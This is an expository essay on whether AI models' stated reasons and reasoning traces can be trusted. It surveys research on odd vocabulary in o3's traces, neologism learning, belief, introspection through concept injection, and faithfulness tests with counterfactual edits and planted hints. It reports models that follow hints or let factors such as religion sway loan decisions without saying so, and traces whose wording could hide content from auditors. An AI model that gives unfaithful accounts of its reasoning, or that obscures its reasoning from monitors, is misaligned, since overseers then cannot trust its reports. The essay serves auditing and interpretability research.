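Experiments on small models show that a model can acquire useless words without getting worse at its task. In one case, researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems while making its choice of tokens unusually random. In several runs it wrote more and more nonsense words, but its accuracy held steady or rose. The steps that led to the answer stayed readable between the nonsense words, which the model seemed to have learned to ignore. Few developers would train a large model this way, so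 the result shows only that this can happen.

The strange words could also be noise from a fault in how someone is running the model, unrelated to what it learned. That is probably what happened with R1. Such noise should vary from host to host and can garble final answers as well as traces. It doesn't explain o3's vocabulary, because the same few words kept recurring and the final answers were readable.

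One researcher gave o3 a string of words that it often uses in its own reasoning, including "marinade", "illusions" and "vantage", and told it to keep thinking until it had worked out what they meant. In its trace, o3 counted letters, looked for synonyms and tried simple ciphers. It then repeated a 14-word phrase made of such words 14 times in a row, apparently without recognising that this was the same sort of text it was trying to decode. This is some evidence against the idea that these words form a private language that o3 understands. But a model may treat words in a user's message differently from words in its own reasoning, and people are often bad at explaining words that they use without difficulty.

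Different words may have different explanations. Researchers who compared traces from different stages of o3's training report that the long repetitive strings mostly appeared after safety training, whereas the changes in words like "watchers" were there before it. The strings look like habit, since repeating a phrase 14 times is a very inefficient way to communicate, but "watchers" seems to have a use. A word could also start as a habit and acquire a use later, if a model that already wrote it in certain situations came to rely on it.

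An auditor could help separate these explanations by deleting a word from a trace and having the model continue. If the model's answers stay the same, the word was probably a leftover. If they change, she should next put an unrelated word in its place. If the unrelated word works just as well, the model needed a token in that position, but not that particular one. If only the original word works, she has shown that it has a specific effect, but she still doesn't know what it means.

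### Whether newer models write more plainly

In its February 2026 *system card* for GPT-5.3-Codex, the report on testing that accompanied the model's release, OpenAI says Apollo Research found that the model often includes non-English words in its reasoning. Tokens in non-Latin scripts made up 0.55% of its reasoning, or about one token in 180. That is more than thirty times the 0.016% for GPT-5.

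Apollo Research found that these foreign words often made sense as substitutes for the English ones, and that they were more frequent when the model's reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. When the words are sensible substitutes, the trace is harder to read but has the same content as it would in English, so a translator could make it readable again. If the reasoning has degraded, the translated text might still make no sense.

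People who study these traces disagree about whether models' reasoning is becoming more readable. Some think o3 was an exception. In their experience, other developers' reasoning models, including some more capable than o3, write something close to ordinary English, so strange language can't be necessary for good reasoning. They suspect that a quirk of OpenAI's training produced the vocabulary and that later OpenAI models inherited it by learning from o3's traces. They expect OpenAI to remove it eventually because it has no benefit.

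Others reply that readable traces may be readable only because developers made them so. A developer can reward readable reasoning directly, or begin training a new model on an older model's readable traces. DeepSeek trained R1 on readable examples because the reasoning of its predecessor, R1-Zero, mixed languages and was hard to follow. On this view, a model's wording drifts from plain English whenever training rewards only the final answer, so plain English in a trace is a sign that someone intervened.

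The public evidence isn't good enough to decide between them. OpenAI doesn't release its models' raw traces, so outsiders depend on excerpts. Excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain words like "marinade" and "illusions", while two published traces from GPT-5.2 don't. Anyone can download the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but the study with Apollo Research did not find the vocabulary in that model, so nobody outside the company can experiment on the words directly.

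If the second view is right, training a model to write readable traces could mislead auditors. The model may replace "disclaim illusions" with ordinary phrases, but nothing in the training would ensure that those phrases have their ordinary meaning. The trace would get a better legibility score, and the auditor would no longer see the odd wording that gave her reason to be careful.

### Adding a word on purpose

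The words in o3's traces are hard to interpret partly because nobody recorded how they got their uses. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind avoided this problem by giving new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model with public weights.

*Neologism learning* adds one entry to the model's table of token vectors, for a token *c* that didn't exist before, and training adjusts only that entry. The model's existing vectors and all its other weights stay as they were. If we write E(*c*) for the new vector, the method looks for

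- the E(*c*) that minimises the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻) over the training examples

where x is a question followed by "Give me a *c* answer", y⁺ is an answer with the trait that the researchers want the word to stand for, and y⁻ is the sort of answer the model would normally give. L gets smaller as the model comes to prefer y⁺ to y⁻, and as y⁺ becomes more likely than it was before training.

Suppose the trait is answering in one sentence. The researchers show the model 700 questions, three times each with different answers, without ever telling it that *c* means "one-sentence". The vector for *c* gradually changes until "Give me a *c* answer" makes one-sentence answers likely. Nothing else in the model changes, so the new word's effects must result from how the old weights respond to the new vector.

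They can then ask the model what the word means, which they call *self-verbalization*. In one version, they ask for synonyms. In another, they ask the model twelve open-ended questions, such as what *c* responses are like, and have a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, combine the replies into one definition. The training examples contained no descriptions of the new words, so a model that can describe one was not directly trained to do so.

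The description could still be wrong, so Hewitt and colleagues check it with *plug-in evaluation*. They remove the new word from the prompt, put the definition or synonym in its place, and see whether the model behaves in the same way. They report how much of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples each version closes:

- gap closed = (score with the word or definition − normal score) / (score of the training examples − normal score)

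For instance, Gemma normally averaged 42.9 sentences per answer and the one-sentence training examples averaged 1.2, so a word that brought Gemma's average down to 1.2 would close 100% of the gap. The results for seven traits, tested on 100 new questions, were as follows.

| Trait | New word | Definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
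| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked about as well as the training examples gave reason to hope, except for long answers. They worked even for subjects as specific as islands or payments, which the model had to bring into answers about something else. The definitions often worked too, though the one for frequent use of "like" mostly failed. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemma's replies about that word used "like" a lot and that Gemini picked up on this. If so, part of the definition came from Gemini observing Gemma's behaviour, not from anything Gemma could say about the word.

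### Telling rival meanings apart

The researchers know every use that shaped a new word from this method, which is rarely possible for an ordinary word, and training corrected each use that didn't fit. Still, the uses are compatible with more than one meaning. For example, a word trained on one-sentence answers could mean "one sentence long" or just "short", since those answers are both.

Hewitt and colleagues trained Gemma on three new words together: one for short answers, one for answers with more numbers, and one for answers that Gemini would rate as more probable than a comparison answer. Ordinary English has no word for that last trait. When the researchers used the new word to ask for this trait alone, 67% of Gemma's answers had it, compared with 28% when they put five examples in the prompt instead.

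The new word probably does not just mean "short", although 63% of those answers were also short. The researchers also combined it with the word for numbers. Gemini assigned a higher probability to 10% of Gemma's answers when the request included only the word for numbers, and to 24% when it included both words. The share of short answers stayed at about 4%, so a word for "short" would not explain the increase.

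This is the best evidence in the paper that the model had picked up one meaning and not a rival, because the two meanings lead to different numerical answers, just as "fluctuating" and "likely to stop" can be told apart in the translator's file. The experiment excludes the most obvious rival but not every one, since the word might stand for some feature of style that Gemini favours.

### Asking for a "lack" answer

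In an early, informal experiment, the researchers trained a new word on one-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms of it. The list included "absence", "no" and "lack". "Lack" seemed to the researchers to have little to do with answering in one sentence, but when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

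Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym* for "brief", meaning that the two words seem unrelated to people but have similar effects on models. If "lack" meant "brief" when Gemma used it, an auditor might worry that other English words have private meanings too, and that a model could write "lack of income" in a letter and mean something about brevity.

Both models may have been interpreting an odd request using the ordinary meaning of "lack". The researchers judged for themselves that the word was unrelated to brevity, but "Give me a lack answer" isn't grammatical English, and a person who had to obey it might well give an answer that lacked something. When the researchers asked for a lack answer on how to make tiramisu, Gemma's reply included "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Many people would find that a clever response.

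"Lack" also isn't a good synonym for the trained word, since the tiramisu answer is short but has several tiny sentences. The drop to 15.8 sentences closes about 65% of the gap, and that average could include many answers of ordinary length. The effect carried over to Gemini, which makes an accident in Gemma less likely, but both are Google models and may have been trained on some of the same material.

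Other synonyms raise a doubt about the test. Each new word's vector started as a copy of an ordinary word's vector, "accurate" for the three length traits and "single" for the other four. Gemma's synonyms often resemble these starting words more than the trait. For frequent use of "like", it listed "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". For short answers, it listed "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Gemma may have been describing what was left of the old word in the new vector.

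Some of these synonyms still did fairly well in plug-in evaluation. But "accurate", which the researchers had picked as a neutral starting point, also closed 27% of the gap for short answers. Gemma apparently gives shorter answers when asked for accurate ones. So some of the 48% that "precise" closes probably has nothing to do with the new word. A fairer test would compare each synonym with a range of adjectives that Gemma hadn't proposed.

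### Definitions that work and definitions that are right

For the trait of giving wrong answers, the definition closed 127% of the gap, more than the new word did. The definition's instructions were to be "completely unhelpful and brief", to reply with a random word or a string of random characters, and to avoid complete sentences. This differs from what "wrong" means. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, "Qxv7" fits these instructions, but "Sydney", a wrong answer in good English, breaks nearly all of them. A model graded the answers for wrongness, and it evidently gave high marks to those that followed the definition.

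A definition can therefore reproduce the behaviour, as the test measures it, and still give the wrong meaning. Whether that happened here depends partly on whose meaning we are asking about. The researchers wanted the word to stand for incorrect answers. But when they asked Gemma about it, its answer described truncated sentences and random characters, and the new word may really have affected its answers in that way. If so, the definition could be accurate about what the model had learned, though not about what the researchers were trying to teach it. Someone who thinks that designers' intentions fix meaning will say that the word means "incorrect" and that the model misunderstood it. An interpretationist who looks only at the model will say that it means something more like "garbled".

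The results for long answers show the reverse. Gemma's synonyms for the long-answer word included "extensive" and "lengthy", which are both accurate, but they closed only 11% and 13% of the gap in plug-in evaluation. Gemma already wrote nearly 800 words per answer, and asking for a lengthy one didn't add many more. An auditor who trusted the test would have rejected two correct definitions because Gemma couldn't easily write longer answers.

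These experiments are also limited in what they can show about stated reasons. The researchers set up the model so that it could read the new words but not write them, and the words appeared mainly in requests. A model can comply with a request for a one-sentence answer, but the request isn't true or false. To find out whether Gemma could make claims with a new word, the researchers would have to ask it to sort answers by whether the word applies to them, then check whether it sorted new answers correctly.

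An auditor could adapt plug-in evaluation to the lender's model and its word "lowtide". She would take traces that contain the word, replace it with "low winter earnings", and let the model continue to a verdict. Matching verdicts would only weakly support that definition, because "about to go bankrupt" would probably lead to the same refusals. She would learn more from what the model writes before the verdict, especially in files that fit one definition but not a rival, such as one where the applicant's earnings drop in summer. She also has to run the traces with "lowtide" deleted, because if the verdicts stay the same, any harmless replacement would have passed the test.

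## What a stated reason or belief is a claim about

Suppose the lender defines an unstable income as one that varies by more than a third from month to month, and everyone accepts the definition. The translator applies again and gets the same letter, "Declined because income is unstable". The auditor and the lender can still disagree about whether the letter is true, since they may understand "because" differently.

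### Three readings of a stated reason

The letter could be making any of three claims:

- On the *justification* reading, it is true if the translator's income is unstable and this is a good enough ground for declining her.
- On the *grounds* reading, it is true if the model took her income to be unstable and took this to count in favour of declining her.
- On the *causal* reading, it is true if her unstable income, or the model's representation of it, helped to produce the refusal.

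Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action. Philosophers had commonly held that a reason explains an action by showing what made it seem worth doing, and that causes are irrelevant. Suppose two loan officers both see that an applicant's income is unstable, both think this counts against him, and both decline him. One declines him for that reason. The other declines him out of dislike for his neighbourhood, and would have done so whatever he earned. Both officers had the same ground available, so having it can't be what makes "because his income is unstable" the right explanation of only one decision. Davidson concluded that the thought about income must have caused one decision and not the other, and he challenged his opponents to find a better account.

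But a consideration can cause a decision without being the reason for it. Davidson later described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and realises that he could let go. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His wish caused him to let go, but it wasn't his reason for letting go. Similarly, suppose the translator's many uneven payments make her file too long for the lender's model to read in full, and the model declines it as incomplete. Her unstable income has then caused the refusal, although the model never treated it as a reason to refuse.

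The translator's income is unstable in each of the following cases, but the letter's truth varies.

| What happened | Justification | Grounds | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instability is a good ground, but the model responded only to her postcode | True | False | False |
| Instability is a good ground and the model counted it against her, but her postcode alone settled the verdict | True | True | False |
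| The model declined her on account of the instability, which is a poor ground given her ten years with the same clients | False | True | True |
| Instability is a poor ground, and it led to the refusal only by making the file too long | False | False | True |

If a lender answers her complaint by showing that people with unstable incomes often miss payments, it is defending the justification reading, which doesn't depend on anything about the model. The translator will probably assume that the letter is true on all three readings. The auditor can avoid the ambiguity by giving a separate verdict on each reading.

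### Readings of "I believe"

Reported beliefs have a similar ambiguity. Suppose the model reads the translator's agreement with one of her clients and writes, "I believe the contract is void." This could be a cautious claim about the contract, in which case it is true if the contract is void. It could also be a claim about the model, which would be true if the model takes the contract to be void, even if the contract is valid.

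If the contract is valid but the model leaves its payments out of every total, the statement that the contract is void is false about the contract but plausibly true about the model. If the contract is void but the model still counts the payments, the statement is true about the contract but plausibly false about the model. Some statements make both claims at once. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, suggest splitting "I am quite sure that *p*" into *p* and a comment on the speaker's own confidence. The auditor can then check each part separately.

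### Which states of a model could be beliefs

The statement about the model can be true only if a model can have beliefs, or something close enough. Hofweber and colleagues grant that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. Their test, also used in the argument from belief to content, is whether a state's standard of correctness is truth. A false belief is defective even if it's useful.

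They argue that a model trained only to predict text fails the test. Its internal states are supposed to help it assign the right probabilities to the next token, and any picture of the world it may have built up is only a means to that end. A false picture might predict the text more efficiently because it was simpler, and it would then be doing what it was supposed to do.

Other models may pass, because human raters who reward truthful answers can give a model's states the further purpose of being true. A camera connecting the model to its surroundings might do the same, as might training on text that developers deliberately chose for its truth. Text that just happened to be true wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't change what the states were for. Hofweber and colleagues admit that raters reward what they believe to be true, so the connection to truth may be too loose. Since raters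 can't check what caused a verdict, a model could also have beliefs about the translator's contract but none about its own reasons.

The main objection is that the argument would also count against people. Evolution selected brains for survival and reproduction, and a false belief can help with both, but people's beliefs are still supposed to be true. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann use this comparison to argue that training on prediction doesn't rule out belief. Like Chalmers, they note that tracking the truth can help a model predict text. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that a state's being true can be useful without it being the case that the state ought to be true. They would then need to explain how that standard came to apply to human beliefs.

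For models that do have beliefs, they propose a way to measure how strong a belief is. We ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all the answers that agree, as(*p*), and of all those that disagree, ds(*p*). The strength of the belief is

- cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

Suppose the model has a 54% chance of agreeing that the contract is void, a 6% chance of disagreeing, and a 40% chance of answering that it can't give legal advice. Hofweber and colleagues' formula leaves out the last kind of answer, so the model's credence is 0.54 / 0.60, or 0.9. They don't count "I am quite sure" as an agreeing answer, so an auditor could compare the confidence a model expresses with the credence she measures. But the formula relies on what the model would answer, and they say that it won't work for a model that can lie.

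### Logging a system's attitudes

Chalmers wants researchers to build a *thought logging* system that lists a model's attitudes as they change, based on facts about the model's computation and relevant surroundings rather than on its answers. For a chess program, the log might record a goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, a goal of making the move, and then the move. A complete log is impossible, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, but the log could be limited to attitudes that are active or important.

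An extension he calls *reason logging* would help the auditor most, because it would link an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the earlier one played a substantial part in forming it. If the log linked the judgment that the translator's income is unstable to the goal of declining her, it would support both the grounds reading and the causal reading of her letter, but it would not show that the refusal was justified.

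No existing method comes close to this. One method, called a *sparse auto-encoder*, breaks a model's activity into features that people can often interpret. In a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest auto-encoder had 34 million features, of which only about a hundred were active at once. But knowing which concepts are active isn't enough to know what the model judges. In Chalmers's example, the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active whether the model represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Similarly, *unstable* and *decline* could both be active even if the model judges that instability is no reason to decline.

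Researchers can also train a *probe*, a small classifier that detects some piece of information in a model's internal activity. Some probes recover whole propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy, by detecting which name the model has tied to which country. Levinstein and Herrmann object to treating a probe's output as a belief. They tested probes trained to separate true statements from false ones, and found that those trained on ordinary statements often failed on statements containing "not". They also examined a method that needs no labelled examples and searches for any feature that a statement has exactly when its negation lacks it. Truth is one such feature, but being what most people would say is another, so the method may not find truth.

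Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler later offered an explanation of the trouble with "not". They found that truth affects a model's activity along two directions, one that is the same for all statements and one that reverses for negated statements. In simplified form, the part of the activity that depends on truth is

- τ(*g* + *n*) for ordinary statements
- τ(*g* − *n*) for negated ones

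where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *g* and *n* are the two directions. A probe trained only on ordinary statements learns *g* + *n*, which can be useless or even reversed on negated statements. A probe trained on both kinds can find *g*. This answers the complaint about generalisation, but not the worry that *g* may track something other than what the model believes. In later work, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed that a representation should count as a belief only if it is accurate, coherent with the others, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its behaviour.

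### Whether psychological words keep their human meaning

Nearly every past use of "I believe" was by people talking about themselves, so it's not obvious that the phrase means the same thing when a model applies it to itself. If a model's words do have the meanings that people gave them, a model's reported belief should be a claim about the same sort of state as a person's reported belief.

One argument that a model's words have their usual meaning comes from the mistakes models make. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini's description included reading the poem aloud several times. Comșa and Shanahan call this clearly false, and it is false only if "read aloud" has its usual meaning. The translator would likewise read "I believe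 the contract is void" as ordinary English. The argument is even stronger for "because", since people already use it for things without minds, as when a bridge collapses because of rust.

The argument against is that human practice connected these words to something in people, but training may not have connected them to anything in the model. When a person reports a belief, others can compare it with what she later does, and they correct her if the two don't match. A model learned the phrase from people's reports about themselves, and Comșa and Shanahan think the description of the poem was mimicry of such reports. Developers may then train a model to describe itself in an approved way, so its later use of "believe" could depend more on company policy than on its states. If a word's meaning depends on what its use tracks, "believe" may not have its human meaning when a model uses it.

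Mimicry alone doesn't show that a model's words have private meanings, because a copied word can still be used to make a false claim. Gemini sometimes denied having a "sampling temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's output is, and in some replies confused it with body temperature. These replies look more like signs of ignorance than of a private meaning.

People may also not have settled whether belief requires consciousness, because they only had to describe people and animals. Jackman's islanders similarly hadn't settled whether "aves" included planes. Chalmers thinks there are several notions of belief, and that disputes about which one is *really* belief are partly verbal. On one notion, a model that treats the contract as void in everything it does believes that it is void, but on another it doesn't, because it isn't conscious.

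This seems the most plausible view of "believe", and it still leaves the auditor plenty to do. If the model writes that it believes the contract is void but otherwise treats it as valid, its statement is false on any plausible notion of belief. If the model has everything belief might require except consciousness, the auditor can report that it consistently treats the contract as void, and leave out the disputed word "believe".

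### Reports about weights

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether models can report facts about themselves that they couldn't have copied from people. In one small example, Comșa and Shanahan set Gemini's sampling temperature low or high, then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge the setting from that sentence. At the low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At the high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love and answered "HIGH". They count this as a minimal case of introspection because the setting caused the style and the style caused the answer, though they didn't measure how often it works. Anyone else who read the sentences could have made the same guess, so an auditor would learn little from asking the model.

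Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran a test closer to the translator's letter. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary agents. One agent, Macbeth, chose between condos that differed in five respects, such as ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight from −100 to 100 for each of the five, and the agent always chose the condo with the higher weighted total. The training data contained 50 choices for each agent but never the weights.

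They then estimated the weights each model was using from 5,000 new choices and asked it, in separate conversations, how heavily it was weighing each feature. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models' answers to the same questions correlated with those weights at 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos doesn't explain the result. Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for agents whose weights hadn't appeared in those examples. It also improved the models' reports of weights that nobody had trained into them.

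This is good evidence that a model's stated reasons can carry information about what drives its choices, but it's far from enough to rely on for one letter. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and a model that reports its usual weights accurately can still be wrong about what decided a particular case. Plunkett and colleagues are agnostic about whether the models introspected. The training that taught a model to favour high ceilings might also have taught it to describe itself as favouring them.

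*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found no evidence that models can introspect on what they know about language. It also questions earlier evidence that a model can predict its own answers better than another model can, because the two models may simply differ in their training.

### Injected concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed Claude's internal state himself, so he knew what a correct report would be. To get a vector for a concept such as "bread", he recorded Claude's activity when someone asked it about that word and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then told Claude that he might inject a "thought" into its activity, added the vector on some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

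Lindsey counted a model's answer about its internal state as introspection only if the answer was accurate and depended on that state, the model hadn't worked it out by reading its own earlier output, and the model represented the state as its own before reporting it. He didn't test the last requirement directly.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept on about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and in the best part of the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models Lindsey tested never reported one. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward yes doesn't explain the result. In one failed trial, the injected concept was "ocean", and Claude denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm. Even in successful trials, Claude may have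 invented its remarks about how the thought felt.

In another experiment, Lindsey put the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude answered that it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activity from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as its own. So the answer depended on an earlier internal state as well as the visible text. The second answer was still wrong, in a sense, because Lindsey had put both the state and the word there.

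Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best injection point, Alibaba's Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable replies, but it never named the right concept in more than 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and then fall back on a common, concrete word. Some of the detection may also be spurious, because with concepts injected, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it felt as if it had hands, although this was well below its rate for injected thoughts at the same setting.

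"Income is unstable" could be a default answer, like "apple". A lender's model might detect that something about a file counts against it and then write the reason people give most often. The auditor should therefore be more suspicious of a common reason than of an unusual, specific one, unless she has independent evidence for the common reason.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models detect injections specifically. They added trials in which they left the model's activity alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two of the open models that had seemed to detect injections often reported one in these trials too. When the researchers had the models choose between a manipulated prompt, a manipulated internal state and neither, the models couldn't reliably tell the first two apart. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this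 test on Lindsey's Claude models, and they don't claim that models can't introspect.

Their deeper objection is that a report can be accurate without introspection in the strong sense. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeded a threshold, without representing its own states. This objection matters for a theory of minds, but it matters less for the translator's letter, which can be true on the causal reading however the model came to write it. The auditor does need to know the mechanism if she wants to rely on reports in new cases, because a threshold that works for one kind of file may fail for another.

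The prompt can also change the result. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a model identified earlier injections in 39.9% of cases, with 0.8% false alarms, when the prompt included a document explaining how a model might be able to do this. Without such a document, injection made almost no difference to its answers.

### What a model is poised to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the representations that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does so (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They called these the J-space. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still talked normally but lost more complex abilities.

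*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses the findings from the perspective of specialists in the neuroscientific theory that inspired them. That theory holds that the brain makes a small part of its activity widely available for reasoning and report. The findings are useful to an auditor mainly for what they show about what a report can leave out, rather than for what they show about consciousness. Anthropic says the J-space isn't involved in most of what a model does. A representation of the translator's unstable income might be active in the J-space and help produce the verdict, while her postcode affects the verdict by some other route. "Because income is unstable" would then be true on the causal reading but leave out the cause she most needs to know about. The J-space might also contain the phrase only because the model is about to write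 it, so the auditor would have to change that representation and see whether the verdict changed.

### Who "I" refers to

A report about a speaker can't be true or false until we know who the speaker is. In human speech, "I" refers to whoever is talking, but in a model's output it could refer to at least two things, the network that calculates the tokens or the character that the network presents.

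Suppose the lender instructs its model to write as Clara, a loan officer with twenty years' experience, and Clara tells the translator, "I've seen many incomes like yours." This is false of the network and true of Clara only within the fiction. But "I declined you because your income is unstable" can't be true only within the fiction, because the translator was really denied the loan. The auditor should take this "I" to refer to whatever made the decision.

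The Macbeth experiment shows why an auditor can't ignore the character either. Shakespeare's Macbeth has no opinion about ceilings, so a report of how much ceiling height matters to him has to be about GPT-4o. The report is true or false of GPT-4o only while it plays Macbeth, because it weighs condo features that way only in that role. An auditor who removed the Clara instructions before testing the lender's model might therefore test different dispositions from the ones that produced the letter. Lindsey's results give a similar reason for caution. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had injected, although they shared their initial training with versions that didn't.

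Comșa and Shanahan also raise the problem that a developer could give one model another model's conversation, and it would continue as though it had been there. If the lender replaced its model overnight, the new one could tell the translator "I declined you because your income is unstable" about a decision it did not make. Comșa and Shanahan partly avoid this problem by treating a single response as coming from a single entity. The auditor can avoid it by recording which version made the decision and which wrote the explanation, and by replacing "I" with the name of the version she is checking.

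### Whether the output has to be an assertion

People may be able to check what a model writes even if the model can't assert anything. It would be unable to if asserting something means taking responsibility for it, as Brandom holds, and a model can't take responsibility. A thermometer's reading of 20 degrees can be wrong even though the thermometer doesn't assert anything.

The auditor needs a reason to compare the sentence with the facts. An assertion by the model is one such reason, and the lender gives her another when it sends the model's sentence to the translator as an explanation. A reasoning trace may contain no assertion by anyone, but the auditor can still find out whether "income is unstable" tends to appear when instability affects the verdict. If it does, the phrase is a useful sign that instability is affecting the verdict.

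Whether the model asserted the reason matters more when the loan applicant wants to accuse someone of lying, or when the model may have been doing something other than describing itself. If the lender asks the model how a typical loan officer would explain the refusal, "because income is unstable" could be a correct answer even if her postcode alone determined the decision. In that case, the same sentence becomes a false explanation when the lender copies it into her letter.

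## Testing a stated reason once its meaning is fixed

On the causal reading, the translator's letter is true if her unstable income helped cause the refusal, and an auditor can investigate that by experiment. Researchers use several kinds of experiment to test whether a stated reason is faithful. All of them depend on an interpretation of what the model wrote, so a wrong interpretation can make a true reason fail the test or a false one pass.

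### Changing one thing in the file

The simplest test is to change what the reason names, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decision changes. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used this method to look for influences that models don't name. They had seven models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. A separate model suggested factors that might sway the decisions, such as religion or a formal tone, and wrote two versions of each application, one that emphasized the factor and one that removed it. The researchers flagged a factor if it shifted decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped.

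Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In two applications that differed only by a sentence about religion, Claude treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as reason enough to reject him in one and as outweighed by his good credit in the other.

Claude's explanation of the refusal left out the applicant's religion, which mattered, but the explanation may not have been false. If a smaller debt would also have got him the loan, both his debt and his religion were causes of the refusal. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a similar argument, that a trace that doesn't mention an influence may be incomplete without being unfaithful. To find out whether the debt mattered, an auditor has to change it and see whether the decision changes.

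The result can also depend on how one changes a factor. In a similar experiment on job applications, some edits signalled gender by swapping pronouns, and others by changing first names or adding words like "male". One version of the gender edit moved Claude's decisions towards women by 5.1 percentage points and another by 2.8. An edit may also change more than the intended factor, and a quality check for this removed 42% of the proposed factors. For example, if an auditor smooths the translator's monthly earnings, she might also remove the months when the account was overdrawn, and then she couldn't tell which change reversed the decision.

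Even "cited" needs interpreting. Grok 4.1 Fast described one applicant's background as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", and the researchers' method counted such remarks as citing the factor. That makes sense in a search for influences that models don't mention. But if the background did affect the decision, Grok misstated its reasons.

### Planting a hint

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues slipped hints about the answer into questions and found that models followed the hints without mentioning them. For *Lie to Me* (2026), Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six kinds of hint. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong answer. In one, a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and in another, it supposedly came from a stolen answer key. Whenever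 a model switched to the hinted answer, Young checked whether its reasoning trace acknowledged the hint.

ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases, the lowest rate among the models, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Chen and colleagues had found 39% for the same model in 2025. Young suggests that the difference comes partly from more explicit hints and partly from how the two studies defined acknowledgment.

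The measured rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging the hint. The rates above come from a Claude model that judged whether each trace *relied* on the hint. Young also used a method that accepted any trace containing certain phrases, such as "the professor believes", and had three other models judge the rest. On the same 10,276 cases, the overall rate was 69.7% by the first method and 82.6% by the second. For the hint about the professor, the rates were 53.9% and 97.3%. Apparently most traces mentioned the professor, but only about half indicated that the model relied on the professor's opinion. To say how faithful these models are, we first have to decide whether "The professor believes it's B" only repeats what was in the question or indicates that the opinion influenced the answer.

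The result also depends on whether one reads the trace or the final answer. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged hints in 87.5% of their traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did so in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. A lender that passes on only the final answer could therefore leave out a cause that the model had stated in its trace.

Some omissions are due to chance, because a model's trace varies between attempts. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* reports that when a hint came from a professor, there was a nearly 90% chance that at least one of 16 traces from Google's gemma-3-4b-it would acknowledge it. Extra attempts hardly raised that chance for hints given as metadata or black squares. *Thought Branches* (2025) examines how an unmentioned hint works by having the model continue its trace from different points. This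 can show whether the hint causes one badly illogical step or a slight bias that builds up through the whole trace.

### Changing or checking the trace

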